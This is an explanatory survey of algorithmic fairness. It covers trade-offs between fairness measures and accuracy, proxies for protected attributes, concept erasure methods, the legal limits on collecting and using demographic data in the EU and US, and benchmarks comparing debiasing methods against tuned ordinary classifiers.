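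A difference can also be real but unjust. If poverty or past discrimination makes one group more likely to default on loans, accurate records will show a higher default rate, and the fairness measures will still conflict. The injustice may be a reason to prefer demographic parity or to spend money on the causes. For COMPAS, nobody can tell from arrest data alone how much of the 12-point gap reflects policing rather than behaviour.

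### What a parity constraint costs

Fairness measures can also conflict with accuracy. Suppose a court will detain 300 of 1,000 defendants and has a correct estimate of each person's risk. It prevents the most crime by detaining the 300 with the highest risk, which means using one threshold for everybody. If that selects a larger share of group A than of group B, demographic parity requires the court to release some people in A and detain people in B with lower risks. Detaining someone with a 20% risk in place of someone with a 30% risk adds 0.1 expected crimes. The first few replacements add less than later ones because the people involved are close to the threshold, and each replacement adds more as the two groups' detention rates get closer.

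Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that the best rule satisfying demographic parity, or equal false positive rates, uses a separate threshold for each group. They then estimated the loss from imposing these constraints on decisions about 3,377 Broward County defendants. For this they built a new risk model that left out race, and they held the share of defendants detained at 30%.

| Constraint | Detainees who would otherwise go free | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
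|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

Dropping the constraints also has a drawback, because a single threshold would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The estimates of extra crime treat arrests as crimes, so if police arrest Black offenders more readily than white offenders, parity would probably add less crime than estimated.

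According to *Fairness vs Performance* (2026), the best rule that satisfies predictive parity may set an upper threshold as well as a lower one for one group. A court following such a rule would detain medium-risk people in that group and release those at the highest risk, because this lowers the group's share of correct flags to the other group's level.

Zhao and Gordon also proved that demographic parity imposes a minimum error when base rates differ, which no improvement in data or methods can remove. In any group, the error rate is at least the difference between the share of people who get a yes and the share who should. If two groups have the same share of yes answers but different base rates, their error rates must therefore add up to at least the gap in base rates. In the running example that gap is 30 points, so at least one group must have an error rate of 15% or more. The original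 classifier makes errors on 20% of each group, a total of 40 points, so a better classifier could reduce errors and also equalise selection rates. Equalised odds has no such minimum, since a perfect classifier satisfies it.

### Measured costs

Rodolfa and colleagues found that reducing disparities between groups caused almost no loss of accuracy in four settings where an organisation could help only a limited number of people. In Johnson County, Kansas, a model chose 500 people for mental health outreach from those at risk of returning to jail. Without adjustment, the share of at-risk people it reached was 40% to 100% higher among white people than among Black people. Using a separate threshold for each race made the two shares nearly equal. The other settings were housing inspections in San Jose, school dropout in El Salvador and crowdfunding for American classrooms. In all four, the share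 of correct selections changed by no more than one percentage point, or five people on a list of 500.

This is probably because many more people needed help than the programmes could reach, so the models could replace one good candidate with another. That would not hold where one group has few strong candidates. These studies also measured correct selections on a short list, whereas Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured crimes by everyone released, so their figures are not directly comparable.

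Results on standard datasets vary widely. On COMPAS data, *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) reduced the gap in equalised odds from 0.242 to 0.130, while accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.8%, which is within the margin of error. Another method in the same comparison cut accuracy to 60.1% and still left a gap of 0.203. A large loss of accuracy may therefore be due to a poor method rather than an unavoidable trade-off.

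The loss of accuracy also depends on the type of model. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) adjusted the outputs of three types of model in an evaluation called FairGround. This reduced the gap in selection rates by 96% to 97% for all three, but accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points for one type, 14.8 for another and 1.0 for the third. Part of the loss came from a change in the decision objective that accompanied the constraint. On COMPAS and on US census data, the loss was at most 3.5 points.

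### When fairness and accuracy rise together

These losses of accuracy are all measured against the recorded labels. If those labels are biased, a classifier can score lower against them while becoming more accurate in fact, which is how fairness constraints help in Blum and Stangl's recovery theorem. *ABCFair* (2024) tested this with school data that has both a biased and an unbiased label for each case, training the classifiers on the biased labels. Fairer classifiers were less accurate when scored against the biased labels but more accurate when scored against the unbiased ones. The methods that seemed to offer the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so a developer who compared methods on the recorded labels, as developers usually do, would have chosen a worse method.

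Varshney and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, proved that one can always describe an ideal dataset on which the fairest classifier is also the most accurate. The proof does not show that the real world resembles this ideal, so a developer still needs evidence that the labels are wrong, and in which direction.

Fairness and accuracy can also improve together when the existing model is poor. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, studied 26 million property sales across 95% of US counties. Tax assessors work with sparse data, so their estimates drift towards the local average. They overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay too much tax. In simulated models, adding more information about the property usually made the estimates more accurate, and gains in accuracy and fairness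 coincided more than 99% of the time. These models predict prices instead of sorting people into categories, and fairness here means equal treatment of cheap and expensive homes. Still, a classifier with weak inputs for one group has similar room to improve.

*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that making a model more accurate reduced its total unfairness across several measures, while existing debiasing methods mostly moved unfairness from one measure to another. The results come from four standard datasets covering reoffending, income, credit and bank marketing.

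## Can bias be removed without looking at gender, race and age?

Leaving gender, race and age out of a classifier's inputs is the simplest remedy for bias, but it usually falls short because the remaining inputs, when combined, tend to contain the same information. Organisations often cite the omission as proof that their software is fair, but leaving out gender, for example, only prevents a program from openly applying different rules to men and women.

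### How proxies rebuild a missing attribute

Suppose a company trains a hiring classifier on the decisions of managers who hired 50% of male applicants and 30% of equally qualified female applicants. Half the applicants are women. The company deletes gender from the records, but three yes-or-no details remain, such as whether the applicant has taken a career break. Each is true of 80% of the women and 20% of the men. Assume that these details have nothing to do with ability, that the managers ignored them, and that within each gender they are unrelated to one another.

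| Details that apply | Share of women | Share of men | Chance that the applicant is a woman | Predicted chance of being hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 51.2% | 1.5% | 49.7% |
| One | 9.6% | 38.4% | 20% | 46% |
| Two | 38.4% | 9.6% | 80% | 34% |
| Three | 51.2% | 0.8% | 98.5% | 30.3% |

Each detail alone identifies gender correctly 80% of the time, and a majority vote of the three does so 89.6% of the time. The last column shows what a classifier learns by fitting the managers' decisions. If the company interviews everyone whose predicted chance is above the average of 40%, it will interview 89.6% of the men and 10.4% of the women. The managers interviewed 50% of the men and 30% of the women, so the classifier widens the gap even though it isn't given anyone's gender. A real classifier would also have inputs that reflect ability, which would reduce the effect.

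Deleting the attribute can also remove information that a model needs to correct for a distorted input, as in the race-blind disease score that underestimated Black patients' risk. It makes bias harder to detect too. A company that keeps no record of gender cannot calculate figures like the 89.6% and 10.4%, so it may never discover the disparity.

### Race in X-rays

Images don't have separate fields that a developer can check and remove, as CVs do, if they might reveal gender, race or age. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. For chest X-rays, they used three collections with about 680,000 images of 209,000 patients. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random member of a group than to a random non-member.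 An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| What the model used to identify Black patients | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, tested on the same collection | 0.94–0.99 |
| Chest X-rays, tested on a different collection | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest CT scans, tested on a different collection | 0.87–0.90 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build, without an image | 0.64–0.65 |
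| Diagnoses alone | 0.57–0.61 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |

The researchers then tried to find the part of the image the model was using to predict race, and failed. Removing information about bone density left the AUC at about 0.95. The model usually did almost as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole. Shrinking the image to 160 by 160 pixels kept the AUC above 0.95, and even 4 by 4 pixels gave better results than chance. After one kind of filtering, the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray, but the model still predicted race well. Blurring reduced the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72, but a picture that blurred would be of little use for diagnosis.

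Gichoya and colleagues did not test whether doctors can identify race, though their work is often summarised as showing that computers can and doctors cannot. They report that radiologists widely believe the task is almost impossible. A model trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75, so disease may contribute more than their other tests suggest.

The finding does not extend to every kind of medical data either. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less well and did not generalize well to other hospitals. Its experiments suggest that the models inferred race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups. However, *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can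 learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

A model's ability to predict race from X-rays doesn't prove that a model trained to find pneumonia uses race. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't establish any new disparities in diagnosis. But they did show that a hospital can't make an X-ray classifier blind to race by editing the images with any of the methods they tried.

### Projecting gender out of word embeddings

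If the attribute is spread throughout the inputs, a developer can try to remove it from the model's internal representation of those inputs. The best-known early attempt was made on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it. Words used in similar ways get similar lists, and embeddings learned from ordinary text placed "nurse" closer to "she" and "captain" closer to "he".

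In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues took pairs such as "she" and "he", and calculated the direction g that best captured the differences within them. From every word w that ought to be neutral, they then subtracted the part that lies along g:

w′ = w − (w·g)g

They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that both words were equally far from each neutral word, including "nurse".

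Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that much gender information remains in word vectors after this correction. They tested the words that had been most strongly associated with either gender beforehand. A clustering program, which groups similar items without using labels, still sorted the corrected vectors largely into the original male and female sets. A classifier trained on some of the words could also predict the former association of the others.

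To see why, suppose each word is represented by just two numbers, the first for gender and the second for some other aspect of how people use it.

| Word | Before | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.7) | (0, 0.7) |
| receptionist | (0.5, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) |
| captain | (−0.6, −0.7) | (0, −0.7) |
| engineer | (−0.5, −0.6) | (0, −0.6) |

The gender column is now empty, but the second number still separates stereotypically female jobs from stereotypically male ones. Any program that learns from these vectors can use that number. The projection removed what the researchers used to measure bias, but most of the bias could still appear in other ways.

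Adversarial training penalises a network for any information about an attribute that a second network, the adversary, can find. Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg tested it on tweets in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), with race, gender and age as the attributes. The adversary's accuracy fell to around chance during training, but a new classifier trained on the frozen representation still predicted the attributes at better than chance. Training had hidden the attributes from one adversary, which is easier than removing the information. An adversary's failure is therefore weak evidence of removal, and an audit needs to train a new classifier afterwards.

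### What linear erasure proves

Later researchers wanted a guarantee instead of a failed attack. One approach repeats the projection: train a linear classifier to find the attribute, remove the direction it used, and start again until linear classifiers find nothing. *LEACE* (2023) replaced the repetition with a single formula, which for a two-group attribute is

x′ = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ).

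Here x is the representation of one person, μ is the average representation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the numbers in the representations vary and how they vary together. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) rescales the representations so that they vary equally in every direction. P then keeps only the part that lies along the one direction in which the two groups' averages differ, and Σ^(1/2) converts the result back to the original scale.

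After this edit, both groups have the same average representation. The averages are equal exactly when, for every convex error function, no linear predictor can guess the attribute with lower expected error than a constant guess. These functions include the ones developers normally use to train linear classifiers. LEACE also makes the smallest average squared change of any edit of its type that achieves this.

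The theorem covers only linear predictors. If half of group A has the value −1, the other half has +1, and everyone in group B has 0, the group averages are equal and no linear predictor does better than a constant one. But squaring the value reveals everyone's group, because it gives 1 for group A and 0 for group B. Neural networks can compute squares, and *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) called removal that holds against nonlinear predictors "largely an open problem".

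Work in 2026 has improved nonlinear concept erasure without fully solving it. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents a method that removes nonlinear dependence gradually and tracks how much useful information each step loses. The method kept more useful information than earlier ones for the same amount of erasure, and did best on representations from more capable models, which keep different concepts better separated. In October, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) still described existing nonlinear methods as offering limited guarantees of complete erasure.

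Even against linear predictors, the guarantee holds only for the data used to calculate the edit. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that some difference between the groups' averages can remain in data from new people. It also shows that this difference grows with the length of the representation and shrinks with the number of examples.

Their main result is more damaging, because it shows that linear erasure can create the kind of bias it is meant to remove. Take the running example, in which half of group A and a fifth of group B are truly positive. Suppose a linear score averages 1 for truly positive people and 0 for truly negative people in both groups, so that people with the same true answer get the same average score in either group. The score then averages 0.5 over the whole of group A and 0.2 over group B, but linear erasure requires those averages to be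 equal. The edit can equalize them by raising group B's scores by 0.3 relative to group A's. Truly negative people in group B then score 0.3 higher on average than those in group A, which makes them more likely to cross a threshold. The edit could instead separate positives from negatives by different amounts in the two groups, but this would also make the groups differ among people with the same true answer.

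He and colleagues prove this in general. If the attribute and the outcome are associated, no representation can prevent linear predictors from detecting the attribute both overall and among people with the same true outcome, unless it also loses all linear information about the outcome. The conflict between demographic parity and equalised odds therefore applies to the model's internal representations too. Better erasure can't resolve it, because even a representation completely independent of the attribute is subject to the same conflict.

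They tested the effect on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, using four image models. In all four, information about the attribute survived LEACE among people with the same label. They also tested 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the information to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube. A chest tube isn't a protected attribute, but the mathematics is the same. Collapsed lungs appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, so the diagnosis alone predicts a tube with an AUC of about 0.89. After LEACE, an attacker with only the edited representation had a lower AUC, so an auditor who compared the two figures would have passed the representation. But the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

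He and colleagues propose removing the difference between group averages separately within each outcome, a linear approach related to equalised odds. The method recovered most of the diagnostic performance that LEACE had lost, with similar leakage among patients who had the same diagnosis. By design, it leaves the attribute detectable overall, and fitting it requires knowing both the attribute and the outcome for each person in the fitting data.

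All of these erasers need examples labelled with the attribute, so developers have to look at gender, race or age to reduce how much information a model has about them. The standard version of LEACE needs the labels once, and can then edit the data representing people whose group is unknown. A more precise version, Oracle LEACE, subtracts the effect of each person's own group, so it needs the group label every time.

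### Training on the hardest cases

Some methods really do work without the attribute. They rely on the fact that a group which a classifier serves badly must contain many of its errors, whoever belongs to it. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues proposed minimising the highest error that any sufficiently large group could have. A simple version of the idea picks a share α, say 20%, and trains the model on whichever 20% of examples currently have the largest errors:

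minimise over θ: the average of R(h_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) over the αn examples with the largest errors

No group that makes up at least 20% of the data can have a higher average error than the 20% of examples with the highest errors. Reducing the average error on those examples therefore limits the average error of every such group, including groups that nobody has identified.

The guarantee can be very loose. If a classifier makes 150 errors on 1,000 people, the worst possible group of 200 includes all 150 errors, an error rate of 75%. This guarantees only that no group of 200 or more has an error rate above 75%, when the worst real group might be at 25%. Smaller groups, such as older women of one minority, get no guarantee.

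*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) proposes a more practical method. The developer trains a classifier briefly, then trains a second one that gives more weight to the training examples the first got wrong. In the hair-colour task, where a network had learned to treat a male face as evidence against blond hair, those examples would include many of the blond men. But the developer has to decide how long to train the first classifier and how much weight to add. The researchers chose these settings by checking worst-group accuracy on a smaller set of examples with known groups, so the method still needs some demographic labels, though far fewer than GroupDRO.

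Some hard cases are mislabelled records rather than neglected people. If a classifier's predictions differ from 10% of the labels, and half of those labels are clerical mistakes, then half of the extra weight goes to teaching it the mistakes. Biased labels are worse. If a manager rejected a well-qualified woman whom the classifier would accept, the training program counts the classifier's prediction as an error, and extra weight on her record pushes the classifier towards rejecting women like her.

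### Guessing race from a name and an address

An organisation with no record of race can estimate it. US regulators and lenders have used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods:

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) / (the sum of the same product over all races)

Suppose for simplicity that everyone is either Black or white, that 60% of people with a certain surname are Black, and that a neighbourhood contains 1 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 4 in 10,000 of its white residents. The two products are proportional to 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so someone with that surname in that neighbourhood has a 0.6 / (0.6 + 1.6) = 27% chance of being Black. The formula assumes that, within a race, surname is unrelated to where people live.

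Even random errors in these guesses distort an audit. The classifier in the running example flags 50% of group A and 32% of group B, a gap of 18 percentage points. If the groups are equal in size and the auditor assigns a random 20% of each group to the other, the people labelled A are 80% A and 20% B, and their flag rate is 46.4%. The rate for those labelled B is 35.6%. The measured gap is therefore 10.8 points, or 60% of the true gap. In general, when a share e of each equal-sized group is misplaced at random, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e.

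Errors in guessing race are rarely random, though, and non-random errors can also make an audit exaggerate the gap. Suppose a lender approves 40% of applicants from mostly Black areas and 60% from mostly white areas. Of its 1,000 Black applicants, 700 live in mostly Black areas and 300 in mostly white areas. Its 1,000 white applicants all live in mostly white areas. The true approval rates are 46% for Black applicants and 60% for white applicants, a gap of 14 points. An auditor who guesses race from the area alone counts the 300 Black applicants in mostly white areas as white, and finds rates of 40% and 60%, a gap of 20 points.

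The auditor could instead use the probabilities as weights, so that an applicant with a 23% chance of being Black counts as 0.23 of a Black applicant. Here that gives the right answer, because the lender treats everyone in an area alike. In general, the estimated rate for a group differs from the true one by

− (average covariance of group and decision among people with the same name and place) / (the group's share of everyone).

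The estimate is therefore correct if group and decision are unrelated, on average, among people with the same surname and address. The method is least reliable for the most direct kind of discrimination. If the lender turns down Black applicants and approves their white neighbours with the same surname, the covariance is negative and the estimate of Black applicants' approval rate is too high.

Correcting a classifier with the same guesses carries their errors into the correction. In the example with 20% random error, the developer could cancel flags at random among people labelled A and add flags at random among people labelled B until both rates are 41%. The audit would then show no gap, but the classifier would actually flag 46% of group A and 36% of group B, leaving more than half of the original gap. Members of group A whom the program had mistaken for B would be worse off, because their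 flag rate would rise from 50% to 54%.

If the developer knew the error rate, they could easily correct the audit figure (10.8 / 0.6 = 18). But measuring the error rate requires a sample of people whose group is known. Even a modest sample would help a great deal, though whether an organisation may collect one depends on the law.

### European law on collecting the data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bans the processing of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. The UK's version of the article, *Processing of special categories of personal data*, has the same list, which includes data revealing racial or ethnic origin and data about health, but not sex or age. An organisation can therefore test a classifier for gender or age bias under the ordinary data protection rules, but it needs an exception to test for racial bias. Guessing race from names may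 not remove the need for an exception, because the ban covers data "revealing" ethnic origin.

The EU's AI Act originally created an exception only for providers of high-risk systems, meaning the firms that develop them or put them on the market. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, replaces that exception with a wider one. The new Article 4a also covers deployers, the organisations that use a system, and AI systems and models that are not high-risk. The regulation's preamble gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences.

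The European Commission wanted to relax the test from strict necessity to simple necessity, but the Parliament and the Council restored the stricter wording, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must also restrict access, record why it needed the data, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends.

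Some debiasing methods fit these conditions better than others. Reweighting, GroupDRO and LEACE need the attribute for a limited time, and the developer can then delete it. Separate thresholds need each new person's race for as long as the classifier runs, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete. Checking every year whether the correction still works is also hard to reconcile with that duty, unless the organisation collects the data again. The ban on sharing could also keep an outside auditor from seeing the records, though a company could run the auditor's tests itself.

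Article 4a permits deployers, and providers of systems that aren't high-risk, to look for bias but doesn't oblige them to. Providers of high-risk systems do have a duty to look for it, but Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the same regulation postponed that duty. Lawmakers made the permission available first so that firms could prepare. In December 2026, a European organisation has more freedom to test for racial bias than it had a year earlier, but no new obligation to do so.

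### American law on using the data

US law focuses more on how an employer uses the attribute. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has barred employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to the practice of ranking job applicants only against others of their own race, which is close to what the Disparate Impact Remover does. The ban on different cut-offs also seems to rule out group thresholds for race and sex in any hiring classifier that counts as a test. It is unsettled whether the provision covers methods that use race only in training, such as reweighting or an adversary. The provision doesn't mention age, which a separate statute covers.

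The same Act has also pushed employers to look for gaps between groups. Disparate-impact liability began with the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). An employer therefore had to watch a test's racial effects but could not adjust the scores by race, so the lawful remedy was to find a better test.

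In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court made even that harder. New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because of their racial pattern, and the Court ruled that an employer may do this only if it has strong evidence that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact.

Federal policy now works against the first half of this arrangement. In April 2025 an executive order directed agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of disparate-impact rules, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026) reported. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) interprets them. According to National Law Review's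 *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), the office reasoned that the commission's reading allows liability for unequal effects alone and so pushes employers to make decisions by race. On 30 June the commission rescinded two documents that were nearly 40 years old, as Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reported, and it has proposed withdrawing its guidelines on hiring tests.

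An employer would be unwise to stop checking because of this opinion, since it doesn't amend Title VII and applicants can still sue under that law or state law. Former leaders of the commission have called the opinion a risk to employers for similar reasons. But an employer that drops a classifier because of its racial effects may now find it harder to show the strong evidence of liability that *Ricci* requires.

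Credit law has moved further. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the amended rule, as summarised in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, states that the Act doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability. The test had been in the rule since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by NCLC, a consumer advocacy group. The amendment took effect on 21 July 2026, but it is unclear whether courts will agree with it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The amended rule also stops lenders from using race or sex to define who qualifies for special credit programmes. Most lenders outside the mortgage market have long been unable to ask applicants their race, so they estimate it from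 surnames and addresses.

Large companies will also no longer have to report the sex and race of their workers by job category. The EEOC voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to end the requirement, which had been in place since 1966, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). When the commission proposed the change in July, it argued that the data are "unnecessary to enforce anti-discrimination laws" (Greene, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, 2026). The reports could never show whether a hiring classifier was biased, because they count employees, not applicants, but outsiders could use them to see which companies were worth a closer look.

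An American employer has few options for fixing a biased classifier. It can collect applicants' race and sex for monitoring, compare error rates, and retrain with better labels or different inputs, so that the finished program applies the same rule to everybody. Even this may be challenged if the purpose was to change the racial balance. Balingit (2026), in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, reported on 19 October that the Court will hear a case about a Maryland school district's admissions policy. The policy doesn't use race, but parents say it was designed to admit more Black and Latino children at the expense of Asian American ones. Lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American children were not under-represented compared with their share of applicants. The justices will decide whether a group that says a race-neutral policy targeted it must show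 such disproportionate harm. The case concerns a public body and no software, but a classifier that used race only in training, to narrow a racial gap, is also a race-neutral rule with a racial aim.

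## Do debiasing methods beat a well-tuned ordinary classifier?

An organisation that may lawfully use a debiasing method still needs to check whether it works. Papers introducing a new method usually report that it narrowed a gap between groups with little loss of accuracy. Broader comparisons have been less favourable, partly because many of the original papers compared the new method with a poorly tuned ordinary classifier.

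### What a fair comparison requires

The settings a developer chooses before training a classifier affect gaps between groups as well as accuracy. These settings include the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes to the model's weights) and the size of each change. When Tan and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers to recognise wavy hair in photographs of celebrities, the gap in accuracy between men and women was 6.8 percentage points with one common optimiser and 7.9 with another. A researcher who tries 100 settings for a new method, but leaves the ordinary classifier on its defaults, may credit the method with a gain that came from tuning. To compare methods fairly, researchers therefore need to tune each one the same amount.

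Results also vary from run to run, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples. In the same benchmark, an adversarial method called LAFTR averaged 70.7% accuracy over five runs on one dataset, 3.2 points higher than ordinary training. But the standard deviation was 7.5 points, so one unusually good run could explain the whole difference.

Using the same data to choose a method's settings and to measure its result can make the method look fairer than it is. Suppose a method does nothing, and chance moves the measured gap up or down by about one point. The best of 100 versions will then look about 2.5 points fairer than it is. Careful researchers choose the settings on a validation set and measure the chosen version on a separate test set, because an improvement due to chance won't carry over to new data.

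### Two earlier comparisons

Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing classifiers*, ran nine experiments on data about income, credit, reoffending, health and schooling. They tested reweighting, random changes to outputs for equalised odds, and a more general method of changing outputs that they devised for the study. They repeated each test on 100 splits into training and test data. In four of the nine experiments, no method achieved full fairness on the test data. In nearly all the experiments, the results varied widely, and on many splits debiasing made the classifier less fair. The uncertainty in the fairness measures was usually about ten times that in accuracy.

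They explain the scatter with a theorem. Suppose training minimises λ × error + (1 − λ) × unfairness. The variance of this quantity, when someone measures it on a sample, then includes the term

(1 − λ)² Σ k_s² σ_s² / π_s,

which adds up over the groups s. Here π_s is the group's share of the population, σ_s² is the variance within the group of whatever the fairness measure compares, and k_s is how strongly the unfairness penalty reacts to a change in that group's rate. The term grows as the developer puts more weight on fairness. It also grows as a group gets smaller: other things being equal, a group that makes up 5% of the population contributes ten times as much as one that makes up 50%. Experiments on artificial data confirmed that the fairness measure varied more when one group was rare.

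A developer may do better by debiasing only partway, for example by moving each training weight halfway from 1 to its full reweighted value. Partial debiasing gave fairer classifiers on new data in 12 of the 27 combinations of experiment and method.

However, part of the failure came from the study's design. Six of the nine experiments measured either predictive parity or its counterpart for negative predictions. Reweighting and the equalised-odds method don't target those measures, and equalised odds conflicts with them when base rates differ between groups. Agrawal and colleagues also left every model on its default settings. Their results are good evidence that fairness measurements are noisy, but weaker evidence that the methods are useless.

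Chen and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 17 versions of 12 methods, eight tasks, seven types of model and 50 repeats. Accuracy fell significantly in 66% of cases. How often fairness improved depended on the measure:

| Measure | Share of cases with a significant improvement |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 59% |
| Equal opportunity | 52% |
| Average gap in true and false positive rates | 50% |
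| Equal error rates | 24% |

Both fairness and performance got worse in a quarter of cases. The method that most often improved fairness works by hiding group information in the inputs, but it caused a large loss of performance in 89% of cases.

They also compared each method with a crude alternative, which replaces a random share of the classifier's answers with the more common answer in the data. In the running example, "no" is the correct answer for 65% of people. Replacing half of the classifier's answers with "no" would halve the gap in selection rates, from 18 points to 9, and cut accuracy from 80% to 72.5%. A debiasing method that reduces the gap by the same amount should lose less accuracy. Reweighting beat the crude alternative, or improved both fairness and performance, in 77% of cases, the highest share of any method. The worst method did so in 13%.

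This study also used default settings for its traditional models, so it could show that debiasing often gives disappointing results, but not how much a developer could achieve by tuning an ordinary classifier instead.

### NH-Fair: tuning every method

Tan and colleagues designed NH-Fair, published in February 2026, to answer that question for images. They compared ordinary training with 13 other methods on seven datasets. Four of the datasets show people, two show skin conditions, and one shows birds. For each combination of method and dataset, they tried 100 to 200 settings and averaged the results of five runs. The experiments took more than 10,000 hours on high-end graphics processors.

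The name stands for "no harm". A debiased classifier h passes if no group has a higher average error than it had under the ordinary classifier h₀:

E[R(h(X), Y) | G = g] ≤ E[R(h₀(X), Y) | G = g] for every group g.

This rules out closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off, even where some people would accept that.

The researchers chose h₀ from all the ordinary classifiers they had trained. They picked the one closest to an ideal point at which each group gets the best accuracy that any candidate achieved for it. If those best figures are 90% for women and 88% for men, a classifier with 89% and 87% is closer to the ideal than one with 90% and 84%. Although h₀ had no fairness term in its training, the researchers used group labels to select it, so a developer without such labels couldn't choose a classifier this way.

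The table gives the test results for the methods that earlier sections described. Each row covers seven datasets.

| Method | Both groups better | Only the worse-off group better | Both groups worse | Only the better-off group better | Same category in validation and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Contrastive learning | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Mixup | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
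| Adversarial training (LAFTR) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Resampling | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Last-layer retraining | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| GroupDRO | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| GapReg penalty | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that most methods built for fairness don't significantly outperform a carefully tuned ordinary classifier. RandAugment, which varies the training photographs, was the only method that helped both groups on every dataset in both validation and testing. Last-layer retraining seemed to help both groups on all seven datasets in validation, but did so on only two in testing. GapReg's validation and test results fell into the same category on only two datasets.

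They also credit augmentation with consistent gains in parity, but on five of the seven datasets the average accuracy gap was slightly larger with RandAugment than without it. Many of the improvements were also smaller than the usual variation between runs. Among the clearer ones, accuracy for the worse-off gender rose by 1.4 points on FairFace, a dataset of faces, and accuracy for the worse-off skin-tone group rose by 1.8 points on Fitz17k, a dataset of skin conditions. Augmentation looks like an easy way to improve a classifier for everyone, but it did not reliably narrow the gap between groups.

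Methods that directly penalise gaps between groups did narrow some of them, but sometimes with a large loss in performance. MCDP, a penalty method similar to GapReg, was tested on HAM10000, a set of about 10,000 skin-lesion images. The task was to identify malignant lesions, and the two groups were patients above and below 60. MCDP cut the average gap between groups in the share of correct answers, calculated separately for malignant and benign lesions, from about 13 points to half a point. This raised NH-Fair's equalised-odds score, which is 100 minus that average gap, from 86.79 to 99.52. But AUC, here on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, fell from 84.67 to 80.29 for the age group with the worse results.

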